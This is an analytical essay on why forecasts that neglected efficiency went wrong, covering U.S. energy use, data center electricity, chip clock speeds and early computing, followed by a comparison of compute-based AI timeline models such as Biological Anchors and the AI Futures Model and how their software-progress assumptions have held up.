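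Sterman (1986), in *Expectation Formation in Behavioral Simulation Models*, turned a similar idea into an equation. Let I be the growth rate that recent data indicate and T the growth rate that forecasters believe in. Belief moves toward the data at a speed set by a delay τ:

dT/dt = (I − T) / τ

Sterman's full model also includes a delay for collecting the data and a period over which forecasters look back to judge the trend. If growth drops suddenly from 3.6% to 1.2% and τ is five years, forecasters still expect about 2.1% growth five years later. If they extend that rate for 22 more years, their forecast will be about 20% too high.

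Sterman fitted the model to published forecasts of American energy use in 1980, 1985 and 2000. Forecasts for the same year disagreed, so no single curve could match them all. But for 1980 and 1985, the model's average error exceeded the smallest possible error by only 5% and 2% of the average forecast. Past energy use alone was enough to reproduce forecasts that often came from large and expensive studies. Sterman's explanation is that every model needs some inputs that theory cannot supply, such as future technical progress, and modelers tend to choose values that lead to a conventional answer. As late as 1974, forecasts for 1985 were near 130 quads (a quad is about 1.06 EJ), and actual use was under 74.

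The forecasts for 2000 were well below what exponential growth at the perceived rate would have given, and a straight line fitted them much better. Forecasters evidently either expected percentage growth to slow over such a long period or shied away from the very large numbers that compounding produces. Even so, their forecasts were far too high.

Assumption drag can also produce the opposite error. After the oil shocks, Danish road traffic fell for the first time in decades, and forecasters adjusted their models as if the decline would last. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that when traffic boomed again in the 1980s, the inaccuracy of these forecasts rose from 3% to 55%, with actual traffic far above the forecast. *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003) reports that most analysts expected oil prices to keep rising after 1980, but by 1986 prices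 had fallen to less than half their 1981 level. Assumption drag therefore explains why forecasters miss turning points, but it doesn't imply that they always expect too little efficiency.

A few people foresaw slower growth in energy use. The physicist Amory Lovins argued in 1976 that the United States could follow a "soft path" of efficiency and renewable energy, and his figure for energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right. Some of this was luck, because his path had energy use falling by the end of the century, when it was actually rising by 1.7% a year, and it assumed no nuclear power and far more renewable energy than the country ended up with. A study from the Institute for Energy Analysis also expected slower growth than most analysts did, but its high scenario for 2000, 126 quads (133 EJ), was still about a quarter too high.

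In the late 1970s, nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. The California Energy Commission reasoned that this source of growth in electricity demand was almost used up, and it correctly predicted that demand would slow.

Lovins's analysis was right, but it did not win much agreement at the time. Martin Greenberger and his co-authors surveyed nearly 200 energy experts about the major studies of the 1970s. Experts who favored nuclear power and economic growth gave Lovins's analysis an E, the lowest grade, while those who favored conservation gave it an A−. A reader in 1980 who wanted to follow the best experts would first have had to decide which group to believe.

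### Electricity for data centers

The energy case also applies, on a smaller scale, to data centers. Their electricity use equals the amount of computing multiplied by the electricity per unit of computing. Demand for computing is easy to see and grows very quickly, so an analyst who neglects efficiency gains will predict enormous electricity use.

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published an article in *Forbes* called *Dig More Coal—the PCs Are Coming*. They estimated that the Internet used 8% of American electricity and expected half of the power grid to be running the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey, a co-author of the energy review, checked the calculation with colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and concluded that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. Koomey later estimated that data centers used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2010.

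Few later forecasters held efficiency fixed. In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), Andrae and Edler assumed that efficiency would improve steadily but expected traffic to grow much faster. In their central estimate, the world's data centers would use about 3,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, and in their worst case nearly 8,000.

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, then counted the equipment that operators had actually installed. They measured computing in "compute instances", meaning servers or the virtual machines that share a server. Between 2010 and 2018 the number of instances rose 6.5-fold, while electricity use rose from 194 to 205 TWh, or about 6%. Electricity per instance therefore changed each year by a factor of

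(1.06 / 6.5)^(1/8) ≈ 0.80

which is a fall of 20% a year. A forecaster in 2010 who knew exactly how much computing people would want, but held electricity per instance constant, would have predicted about 1,260 TWh for 2018, six times too much.

Processors became more efficient over this period, but changes in how people used them mattered too. Many servers had been idle most of the time, and operators learned to run several virtual machines on each one. Companies also moved their work out of small server rooms into very large data centers, which need much less power for cooling.

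Those savings were partly one-time gains. An idle server can be filled only once, and cooling overhead cannot fall below zero. Masanet's team estimated that the remaining efficiency gains could offset nearly all the extra electricity needed for one more doubling of compute instances, which were then doubling about every three years. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) put consumption at about 415 TWh in 2024, roughly double the 2018 estimate. Berkeley Lab had expected U.S. consumption of about 73 TWh in 2020, but it later estimated 76 TWh for 2018 and 176 TWh for 2023. It attributes much of the increase to servers built for AI.

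Data centers' electricity use stayed roughly flat in the 2010s because efficiency gains offset growth in computing, but extending that trend would also have produced a wrong forecast by 2023. Even so, the most alarming forecasts still look too high. The International Energy Agency's 2025 projection for 2030 was about 945 TWh, less than a third of Andrae and Edler's central estimate, although demand for AI could still change it.

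### Clock speeds, mainframes and relay stations

Some of the many famous failed forecasts about computing are legends. For example, nobody has found a document or speech in which IBM's Thomas Watson said the world needed only five computers. The cases that follow have identifiable sources.

Around 2000, people commonly judged a processor by its clock speed, the number of cycles it completes per second. The 2001 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, a joint plan the industry used to coordinate its research, projected clock speeds of about 6.7 gigahertz (GHz) in 2007 and 11.5 GHz in 2010. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, but the company canceled a planned 4 GHz version. In 2010, ordinary desktop chips still ran at around 3 GHz, and the fastest mainframe chips ran at a little over 5 GHz.

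The obstacle was heat. A transistor's switching power is approximately

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 why smaller transistors had not made chips hotter. Shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size and C falls to 0.7, V can fall to 0.7, and f can rise by 1.4. Each transistor then uses half as much power, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat per square centimeter stays the same.

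In the early 2000s voltage stopped falling at that rate, because transistors that run at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves the power of each transistor unchanged and doubles the heat per square centimeter. Pat Gelsinger of Intel had warned chip designers in early 2001 that, on current trends, processors would produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor within about five years.

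Chipmakers turned to parallel designs, which put several processors, or cores, on one chip. If voltage can fall in proportion to clock speed, power varies with the cube of clock speed. Two cores at 80% of the original speed then use 2 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.02 times the original power and do 1.6 times the work, if the work splits evenly between them. Many programs do not split evenly. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* puts growth in the performance of a single processor at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 and 23% a year from 2003 to 2011. Graphics chips, which split their work among hundreds or thousands of simple cores, kept improving rapidly, and developers now train AI on chips derived from them.

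The roadmap therefore overestimated the growth of clock speeds because an efficiency gain stopped. But someone who judged progress by clock speed alone after 2004 would have thought that chips had stopped improving and missed most of the progress that followed.

In 1953 Herbert Grosch, an early computer scientist, proposed that computing power rises with the square of a computer's price, so a machine that costs twice as much does four times the work and each calculation costs half as much. Grosch's law fitted the machines of the 1950s and 1960s fairly well, and it implied that an organization should buy one big computer and share it.

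Martin Greenberger, who later surveyed the energy experts, wrote in *The Atlantic* that an on-line "information utility" might be as common by 2000 as telephone service was in 1964, when the article appeared. His argument depended on shared information as well as cheap arithmetic, so Grosch's law only partly explains his forecast.

From 1971, microprocessors put a whole processor on one mass-produced chip, and by the early 1980s people were buying desktop computers in large numbers. In *Grosch's Law Re-revisited*, Ein-Dor (1985) found that Grosch's law still held among machines of the same class but failed between classes, and that the cheapest way to do a job was to use the least powerful type of computer that could manage it. Greenberger's prediction did much better over a longer period, since by 2000 people were using the Internet from home and today they rent computing from remote data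 centers. But those data centers contain huge numbers of microprocessors, the product that undid Grosch's law.

In the October 1945 issue of *Wireless World*, Arthur C. Clarke, then a radar officer and later a science-fiction writer, proposed three orbiting relay stations that would each stay above the same point on Earth and could together carry radio and television to the whole planet. He gave the stations crews. Clarke later explained that he had assumed someone would need to replace burned-out vacuum tubes, which amplified signals before transistors. His assumption was reasonable in 1945, when the new American computer ENIAC had about 18,000 tubes and lost one every day or two. The article also gave the crews scientific work, so tubes may not have been the only reason for the crews.

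Earlier that year Clarke had written to the magazine that such satellites were "perhaps half a century ahead". Engineers at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and in 1964 NASA launched the first satellite to stay fixed above one point on Earth. It weighed about 40 kilograms and had no crew. Clarke was right about the orbit and its use, but his date was about 30 years too late. Military work on large rockets also brought the date forward, so miniaturization explains only part of his error.

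### A stable ratio and a reason to change it

In each case forecasters relied on a relationship that had been steady for years. Statistical forecasting assumes that patterns in the data will stay constant, and the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis argues in *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy* (1981) that forecasters tend to forget this assumption or fail to state it.

| Forecast | Relationship treated as steady | Cost that gave people a reason to change it | What happened |
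|---|---|---|---|
| US energy use in 2000 | Energy per dollar of output | Energy prices after 1973 | Use was about half the 1972 forecast |
| Data center electricity | Electricity per unit of computing, or its slow decline | Power bills and idle servers | Use was nearly flat to 2018, then doubled by 2024 |
| Clock speeds in 2010 | Performance per clock cycle | Heat | Speeds stalled and chips gained cores |
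| Shared central computers | Lower cost per calculation on larger machines | The price of a large machine | Small computers spread first |
| Crewed relay stations | Size and reliability of radio equipment | Failures and power use of vacuum tubes | Small satellites arrived about 30 years early |

Forecasters seem to have neglected efficiency because energy per dollar of output hadn't changed for decades, so they saw no need to forecast it. This is a somewhat different mistake from the one in premise 1, which says they missed efficiency because it is harder to see than growth. Anyone could calculate energy per dollar of output from published statistics, and forecasters did.

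The relationships seem to have changed when leaving them alone became expensive. Energy intensity, for example, stayed level while energy was cheap and fell when energy was expensive. Forecasters can check for cost pressure in advance, but it does not guarantee a response. After the embargo, President Nixon announced a plan to end oil imports by 1980 through conservation and higher production, but imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973. The costs of nuclear power also rose for decades, although utilities had a strong incentive to reduce them.

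### How much depends on choosing failures

The three computing cases were picked in hindsight because they are well-known failures, and nobody has drawn up a comparable list of efficiency gains that forecasters expected but never saw. The cases show that forecasters make this error, and how, but not how common it is. Even the roadmap, whose clock speed projections failed badly, was made to plan the shrinking of transistors, and the industry kept shrinking them.

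The choice of episodes may also reflect Koomey's interests, though the measurements don't depend on them. He co-wrote the energy review, the rebuttal of the *Forbes* article and the 2020 study of data centers. He specializes in energy efficiency, so he is more likely to notice forecasts that neglected it than forecasts that relied on it too much.

This objection applies less to the energy forecasts because the forecasters chose the year 2000 themselves, and Craig and colleagues drew on a government summary of dozens of forecasts from 1979, long before anyone knew the result. But the forecasts' errors are correlated, like those in the forecasts of energy technology costs, because nearly all the forecasters relied on the same historical relationship, which the same oil shocks broke.

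Earlier and later forecasts also erred, and not always in the same direction. In 1963 the research organization Resources for the Future published energy projections that were too low for the 1960s, when energy use grew faster than expected. They were about right for 1980 only because slow growth after the embargo offset the earlier error. Their middle projection for 2000, 141 EJ, was too high.

O'Neill and Desai studied forecasts that the US Energy Information Administration made from 1982 onward. The forecasts of total energy use were off by about 2% on average at horizons of less than ten years and by about 4% at 10 to 13 years. The longer-range ones were usually too low. At horizons of ten years or more, forecasts of economic output were more than 15% too high and forecasts of energy intensity were more than 15% too low. Energy use is the product of the two, so these errors nearly canceled.

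So forecasters who had lived through the 1970s expected energy intensity to fall faster than it did, the reverse of the 1972 mistake. O'Neill and Desai could not determine why. The agency may have been too optimistic about efficiency itself, its models may have responded wrongly to rising incomes, or its price forecasts may have been too high, which would have lowered energy use in the model. Even so, forecasters clearly gave too much weight to the decline in energy intensity.

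The same study gives a reason not to judge a forecast only by its total. Errors in two inputs can offset each other and leave the total accurate, and O'Neill and Desai point out that correcting only one of them would have made the agency's forecasts of energy use worse.

Some people avoided these mistakes by using information available at the time. The California Energy Commission counted how many homes still lacked air conditioning. Physicists compared engines and furnaces with thermodynamic limits and found a lot of room for improvement, while chip designers looked at voltage and leakage and found very little. Both groups asked how much further a ratio could move, which can't be read from a chart of its past values.

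## How compute-based AI forecasts are built

Unlike the 1972 energy forecasts, the best-known AI forecasts all account for efficiency by including a figure for software progress. They differ in where the forecaster got that figure and whether it can change as the forecast runs.

### Biological Anchors

Cotra asked what year a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When she released her draft in 2020, she wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had focused on its structure and that many of the numbers were still in flux. That structure has four components: the compute required with 2020 methods, the price of computation, spending, and algorithmic progress (her term for software progress).

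Nobody has trained such a model, so Cotra took the human brain as evidence that some amount of computation is enough, and estimated that amount in six ways. One counts the computation a brain does between birth and age 32, about 10^28 FLOP after her adjustments. Another counts the computation of every nervous system in evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP. Three more estimate the computation needed to train a neural network with roughly the brain's processing power, and differ in how long a stretch of work the model must attempt before its trainers can tell whether a change has helped. These three got 65% of the weight in total. For the middle one, where the stretch lasts between about 17 minutes and 12 days, Epoch AI gives a central estimate of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The sixth starts from the size of the human genome. Cotra reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six were far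 too low.

A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Based on the cash and borrowing power of large technology companies, she expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a share she took from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program.

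Algorithmic progress lowers the compute required. If R is the requirement with 2020 methods and h is the number of years it takes to halve, the model arrives in the first year t after 2020 when

spending(t) × FLOP per dollar(t) ≥ R × 2^(−t/h)

For the middle neural-network estimate, Cotra set h, the halving time of the requirement, at two years and capped the total improvement at three orders of magnitude. By 2040 the price of computation has halved eight times, so $100 billion buys about 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP. The requirement has halved ten times, to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which uses up the allowed improvement. The developer is still short by a factor of about 12. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets together increase the computation the developer can buy about 1.8-fold a year, and the gap closes about four years later, in 2044.

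Cotra repeated this with each estimate and its uncertainty, then weighted the results to get a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100.

### How Cotra set algorithmic progress

Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. Their benchmark was AlexNet, the program that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. They rebuilt six leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, trained each one until it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the FLOP this took. The 2019 model needed 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet had. A curve through the six points implies that the computation needed halved every 16 months, or software progress of about 1.7× a year.

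Cotra also had evidence that commercial programs for a standard set of optimization problems doubled in speed every 13 months between 1996 and 2017 on unchanged hardware. She also had a 2013 survey of six areas of computing, which a colleague read as consistent with the computation needed for a task halving every 13 to 36 months.

She then lowered this rate for two reasons. Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, so large groups of researchers could work directly on reducing the computation it needs, but nobody can do that for a model that does not yet exist. A transformative model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She settled on a halving time of two to three years for five of the six estimates and 3.5 years for the other, which is an improvement of 1.2× to 1.4× a year. She wrote that this choice left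 "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would think it more reasonable to adjust in the other direction.

With this adjustment, compute has a weight of about 80% in Bio Anchors. The weight would have been about 66% if Cotra had kept the 1.7× that Hernandez and Brown measured.

The limit on total improvement may matter as much as the rate of improvement. Cotra allowed between two and five orders of magnitude, with less for the estimates that required less compute to begin with, because they left less to save. In the example above, suppose the requirement halves every 16 months instead of every two years. Algorithmic progress then hits its limit in 2033, and the lines still cross in 2044. Without the limit, they would cross in 2039. This assumes that progress stops abruptly at the limit. If it slows gradually as it nears the limit, a faster rate brings the date forward only slightly.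 A forecaster who wanted to give software more weight in Bio Anchors would therefore have to change both the rate and the limit.

Neither algorithmic progress nor hardware prices were the main subject of Cotra's research. She admitted that she had studied algorithmic progress least, which looks like the bias that critics describe, but she was not much more thorough about chips. She had read none of the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts and interviewed no hardware experts. Rose Hadshar, who compared Cotra's inputs with the answers from a forecasting tournament, quotes her as calling the hardware price forecasts the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken".

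Each estimate uses a single, fixed rate of algorithmic progress, so most of the uncertainty in the forecast comes from the compute required, which spans 13 orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, objected that Cotra should have used distributions for this rate and for the price of compute, and let both change over time.

Epoch AI's later model, the Direct Approach, uses a distribution for the rate of software progress. The baseline is 0.4 orders of magnitude (about 2.5×) a year, with an 80% interval from 1.8× to 6×. That baseline also comes from image recognition, so Epoch multiplies it by a factor for how well the rate carries over to transformative AI. Epoch got the factor by polling its own staff, so the model still relies on the judgment that Cotra made in private, but with an explicit range of uncertainty.

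### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, extended Bio Anchors in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He guessed that the second would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, but thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

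Effective compute in the largest training run is software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of the three growth rates. Davidson fitted an equation relating software to total spending to date on software research, rather than simply extending the past trend in software. He found that each doubling of this total had come with about 1.25 doublings of software. He expected the total to grow by about 25% a year once investors recognize how much AI could earn. Software would then improve by about 31% a year and double every 2.2 years.

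The fit depends on how fast software had been improving. Davidson's framework is more elaborate than Bio Anchors, but he followed Cotra in assuming a doubling time of 2.5 years for the algorithms that matter for human-level AI. He called this conservative, noting that most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years. Assuming faster progress would bring the forecast forward by two to five years. Elsewhere in the same report, when arguing about how quickly AI would become superhuman, he says that software is already doubling about once a year.

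It also lets AI speed up research. If AI can do a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x). Plentiful AI labor raises output further, but the tasks that only people can do limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess for how tight that bottleneck is, the multiplier is at most 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies research output by between two and eight.

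In a simple version without automation, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so closing the 10,000-fold gap takes eight years. Adding some bottlenecks to human investment raises this to 12 years, and adding AI automation cuts it to about five. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the full analysis, which repeats the simulation for 10,000 random draws of the inputs. The median was about three years. Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, ten years before the date he gives for Bio Anchors, although he used the same distribution for the compute required. He attributes about six of the ten years to AI speeding up research and the economy, and about two to faster growth in spending.

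Software progress in Davidson's framework depends on money, researchers and AI labor, unlike technology in the energy models of the 1970s. In Epoch AI's *GATE*, research spending similarly increases both software and hardware efficiency.

### Aschenbrenner's count

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much simpler forecast in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He measured progress in orders of magnitude and added them up. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2×, and he thought algorithmic efficiency had been growing at about the same rate, so each gets a weight of about 50%.

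Aschenbrenner called a third source of progress "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Examples are training it to follow instructions, letting it reason step by step, and giving it tools such as a web browser. He expected large gains from this, but found them harder to put on the same scale and treated them mainly as jumps in usefulness.

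Leopold Aschenbrenner based his forecast on the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, not on an estimate of how much compute a brain needs. He compared that jump to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student, and argued that another of similar size was likely by the end of 2027. He expected effective compute to grow by three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about five. On that basis, he thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

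Aschenbrenner extrapolates software growth from a trend and puts a range around it. In his count, software growth does not slow if chip growth does. But he did start from an up-to-date measurement, and he did not reduce it to reflect the idea that efficiency gains would be harder to achieve for general intelligence than for image recognition.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. It is a loop:

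1. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do.
2. Human and AI coders, together with the compute available for experiments, determine how many experiments a company can run.
3. The quality of the choice of experiments, which the forecasters call "research taste", determines how much the company learns from them.
4. What it learns improves software efficiency, though each further improvement takes more effort than the last.
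5. Better software, multiplied by training compute, gives a higher level of effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The model therefore calculates software growth as an output, and the forecasters calibrate the model to an estimate of the recent rate of that growth. They report that in most of their simulations software contributes more than half of the progress toward human-level AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute-based forecasters consider only chips.

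They have also moved away from using compute to measure how far there is to go. The endpoint is an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version set this endpoint by extending the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. In an update later in 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set it, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

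In a simplified version of the speedup method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast and that the gain above 1× was doubling every five months. He estimated that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20×, so the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The calculation doesn't treat compute and software separately. Extrapolating an output like this is closer to Moore's law, which did well in the audits, than to extrapolating a single input. According to the update, treating training compute as the one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

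The forecasts change over time. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and slightly earlier again in the next update.

Thomas Kwa of METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, reduced the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His central equation is

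dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where S is software efficiency, L the number of human researchers, f the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C compute. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and compute, and β sets how much harder improvements become. Kwa has software improving 5× a year at the start of 2026 and compute growing 2.6× a year until 2029.

The weight formula attributes only 37% of the initial growth to compute. But compute (C) also appears in the equation for software, where Kwa gives it 65–88% of the combined exponent and labor the other 12–35%. Much of what the formula counts as software progress therefore comes from having more chips for experiments.

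*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats research compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, assuming that compute, not labor, is the bottleneck. If A is the level of algorithms and E is the compute used for research, then dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. When both grow at constant rates, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E. In this model, halving the growth rate of research compute eventually halves the growth rate of A. An appendix relaxes the assumption by adding human researchers as an input.

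| Model | Main inputs | Software progress a year | How the forecaster sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors (2020) | Brain-based compute requirement, chip prices, spending, algorithms | 1.2× to 1.4×, up to a limit | Fixed for each estimate |
| Direct Approach | Compute requirement, compute growth, algorithms | About 2.5× (80% interval 1.8× to 6×), before adjustment | Distribution |
| Davidson's framework (2023) | The inputs of Bio Anchors, research spending, AI automation | 1.3× in the past, about 1.4× after "wake up", then faster with AI help | Produced by the model |
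| Aschenbrenner's count (2024) | Compute, algorithms, unhobbling | About 3.2× | Extended trend, with a range |
| AI Futures Model (2025–26) | Compute, researchers, AI coders, research taste, a capability trend | Calibrated to a recent rate, then changes | Produced by the model |
| METR's simpler model (2026) | Compute, researchers, share of tasks automated | 5× at the start of 2026, then changes | Produced by the model |

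### Why forecasters chose compute

Scaling laws make the effect of compute unusually predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and found that the error in predicting text fell smoothly as they used more compute. With the best choice of model size, the error was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute used in training, so ten times as much compute reduced it by about 11%. A developer can use such a law to estimate how well a model will predict text before training it. No comparable law predicts when the next good algorithm will be found. Because the law covers only prediction error, forecasters still need another reference point, such as the brain's computing power or the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, to estimate when AI will gain useful abilities.

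Compute is also easier to measure than software progress. Researchers can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run, and can project it a few years ahead from budgets and construction plans. Epoch AI estimates that training compute in leading models grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9× to 5.7×. The interval for software in the Direct Approach is several times wider, even though it covers only 80%.

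These are good reasons to choose compute as the horizontal axis, but they can be mistaken for reasons to give it more credit. In explaining why Cotra focused on compute, Epoch AI pointed out in 2022 that training compute had grown 10 billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown 44-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 86% of the combined growth. But the first number describes the largest training runs, and the second is Hernandez and Brown's measurement of how much less compute it took to match one image-recognition program from 2012. The comparison uses a broad measurement of compute and a narrow one of software, which was the only number of its kind available. This is the best evidence in the models' construction that ease of measurement has affected the weights.

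In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary of Bio Anchors for general readers, Holden Karnofsky wrote that assuming computing power is the bottleneck could make the forecast too early or too late. Developers also need researchers, experiments and a workable way to let a model practice the most important tasks, and a shortage of any of these would make the forecast too early. It would be too late if someone found a much more efficient way to train models. Karnofsky thought the forecast was more likely to be too late than too early.

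### The bitter lesson

The strongest argument for giving compute a large role in AI forecasts comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that 70 years of AI research show that general methods using computation work best in the end, by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first but eventually stopped helping, and simpler methods using far more computation overtook those programs. His examples include Go, speech recognition, computer vision and chess, where programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs built around human strategy. He thinks this happens because the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, while researchers tend to design methods as though the amount available were fixed.

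In Sutton's history, human cleverness is the conspicuous factor, and experts neglected computation. If he is right, AI researchers spent decades making the opposite of the error in premise 1, and compute-based forecasting was a correction. I find this persuasive as a defense of including compute in forecasts, and of making it central to those that run for decades.

Sutton's essay supports the choice of compute as the axis, but it is much weaker evidence for how to weigh compute against software, and is equally compatible with giving compute a weight of 80% or 40%. Sutton compared general methods with hand-built ones, not the yearly growth of compute with that of efficiency. Finding a general method that can use more computation is itself algorithmic progress. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people were still supplying the ingenuity, such as when designers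 of image-recognition networks built in the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture. Sutton's examples are also famous successes that he chose in hindsight, the same weakness as in the list of failed computing forecasts.

All of these models include software progress, so if they overweight compute, the cause must be the value they give software progress or how they model it. Cotra and Davidson both started from values well below the measurements they cited. It is harder to judge how they model software progress, because the models make opposite assumptions. If chip supplies stalled, software in Bio Anchors would keep improving at a fixed rate until it reached its limit, but in the model with research compute as the only input, software progress would slow down too.

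## How compute-based AI forecasts have fared

Most of the dates in these forecasts are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. When a reader pointed this out, Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that Bio Anchors and Davidson's framework both depend on a rate of software progress that later measurements contradict, and that the measured rate gives an earlier date. A forecast of 2052 may still come true for reasons its author never considered, but its growth rates also apply to past years and can already be compared with measurements.

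### The inputs to Biological Anchors

Cotra's forecast of raw compute was almost exactly right for the first five years. She expected a developer to spend $1 billion on the largest training run of 2025, which at her forecast price would buy about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 4,000 times what GPT-3 used. Grok 3, which xAI released that year, was one of the largest runs and used about that much by outside estimates. Alexander thinks Cotra simply assumed that companies were spending far too little on compute in 2020 and would soon notice.

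She underestimated software progress. Her rate of 1.3× a year would multiply effective compute by about 3.7 over five years, while the measured rate of 3.0× would multiply it by about 240. By 2025, developers therefore had about 65 times as much effective compute as she expected, on roughly the amount of hardware she expected.

On a logarithmic scale, only about a third of that error, the gap between 1.3× and 3.0×, came from Cotra's decision to lower the 1.7× that Hernandez and Brown had measured. The rest was already in their measurement. To reach 3.0×, she would have had to assume that the compute needed for a fixed ability halves every seven or eight months, twice as fast as the only systematic study of AI training then available had found. Alexander similarly argues that rounding the figure up instead of down would still have left the forecast much too late. Cotra had spent little time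 on software, but more time would not have given her a much better number.

Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Hernandez and Brown's figure was low because matching AlexNet was an easy task by the time they measured it. Later research found that software progress is apparently about ten times slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, than on hard ones. A reader asked whether this means that progress on today's hard tasks will slow too. Alexander wasn't sure, but he suggested that the compute needed to reach any one level of ability might fall more and more slowly while the best available ability kept improving at the old pace. If so, forecasters could still use the fast rate to predict frontier progress, but not to predict how little compute it will eventually take to match a given model.

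Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but Cotra's assumptions do not contain that rate. In her forecast, raw compute grows about 5× a year until 2025, then about 1.8× a year until 2040 because spending rises more slowly. With software improving 1.3× a year, effective compute grows nearly 7× a year in the first period and 2.3× in the second. The 3.6× could be an average over both periods, or Alexander may have copied the wrong line of his table, since 3.6× is also the measured growth of raw compute alone.

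The discrepancy affects the weight of compute, which is 80% if the total grows 3.6× and software grows 1.3×, but 69% under Cotra's rates after 2025. If raw compute keeps growing several-fold a year into the 2030s, she will have underestimated compute as well as software, but it is too early to tell.

Cotra may also have misjudged the starting point. She estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one, by comparing human technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have produced much the same estimate in 2000 or 2040. Over 20 years, software progress closes 2.3 orders of magnitude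 of such a gap at 1.3× a year and 9.5 at 3.0× a year, so the same estimate can't have been right throughout.

An error in a forecast's starting point matters less than an error in its growth rate, because it doesn't compound. If the starting point is off by a factor of ten, the forecast date shifts by about 2.7 years when effective compute grows 2.3× a year, and by about one year when it grows 10.7× a year.

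### How far each error moves the date

A simplified calculation can separate the effect of the software error from that of the compute error. Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, covering that distance takes

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

The table starts with Alexander's 3.6× a year, the product of 1.3× for software and about 2.8× for compute, then shows the result of replacing one or both factors with the measured rates.

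| Assumptions | Growth a year | Years needed | Arrival, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's summary of Cotra | 3.6× | 21.6 | about 2042 |
| Only compute corrected, to 3.6× | 4.7× | 17.9 | about 2038 |
| Only software corrected, to 3.0× | 8.3× | 13.0 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 | about 2032 |

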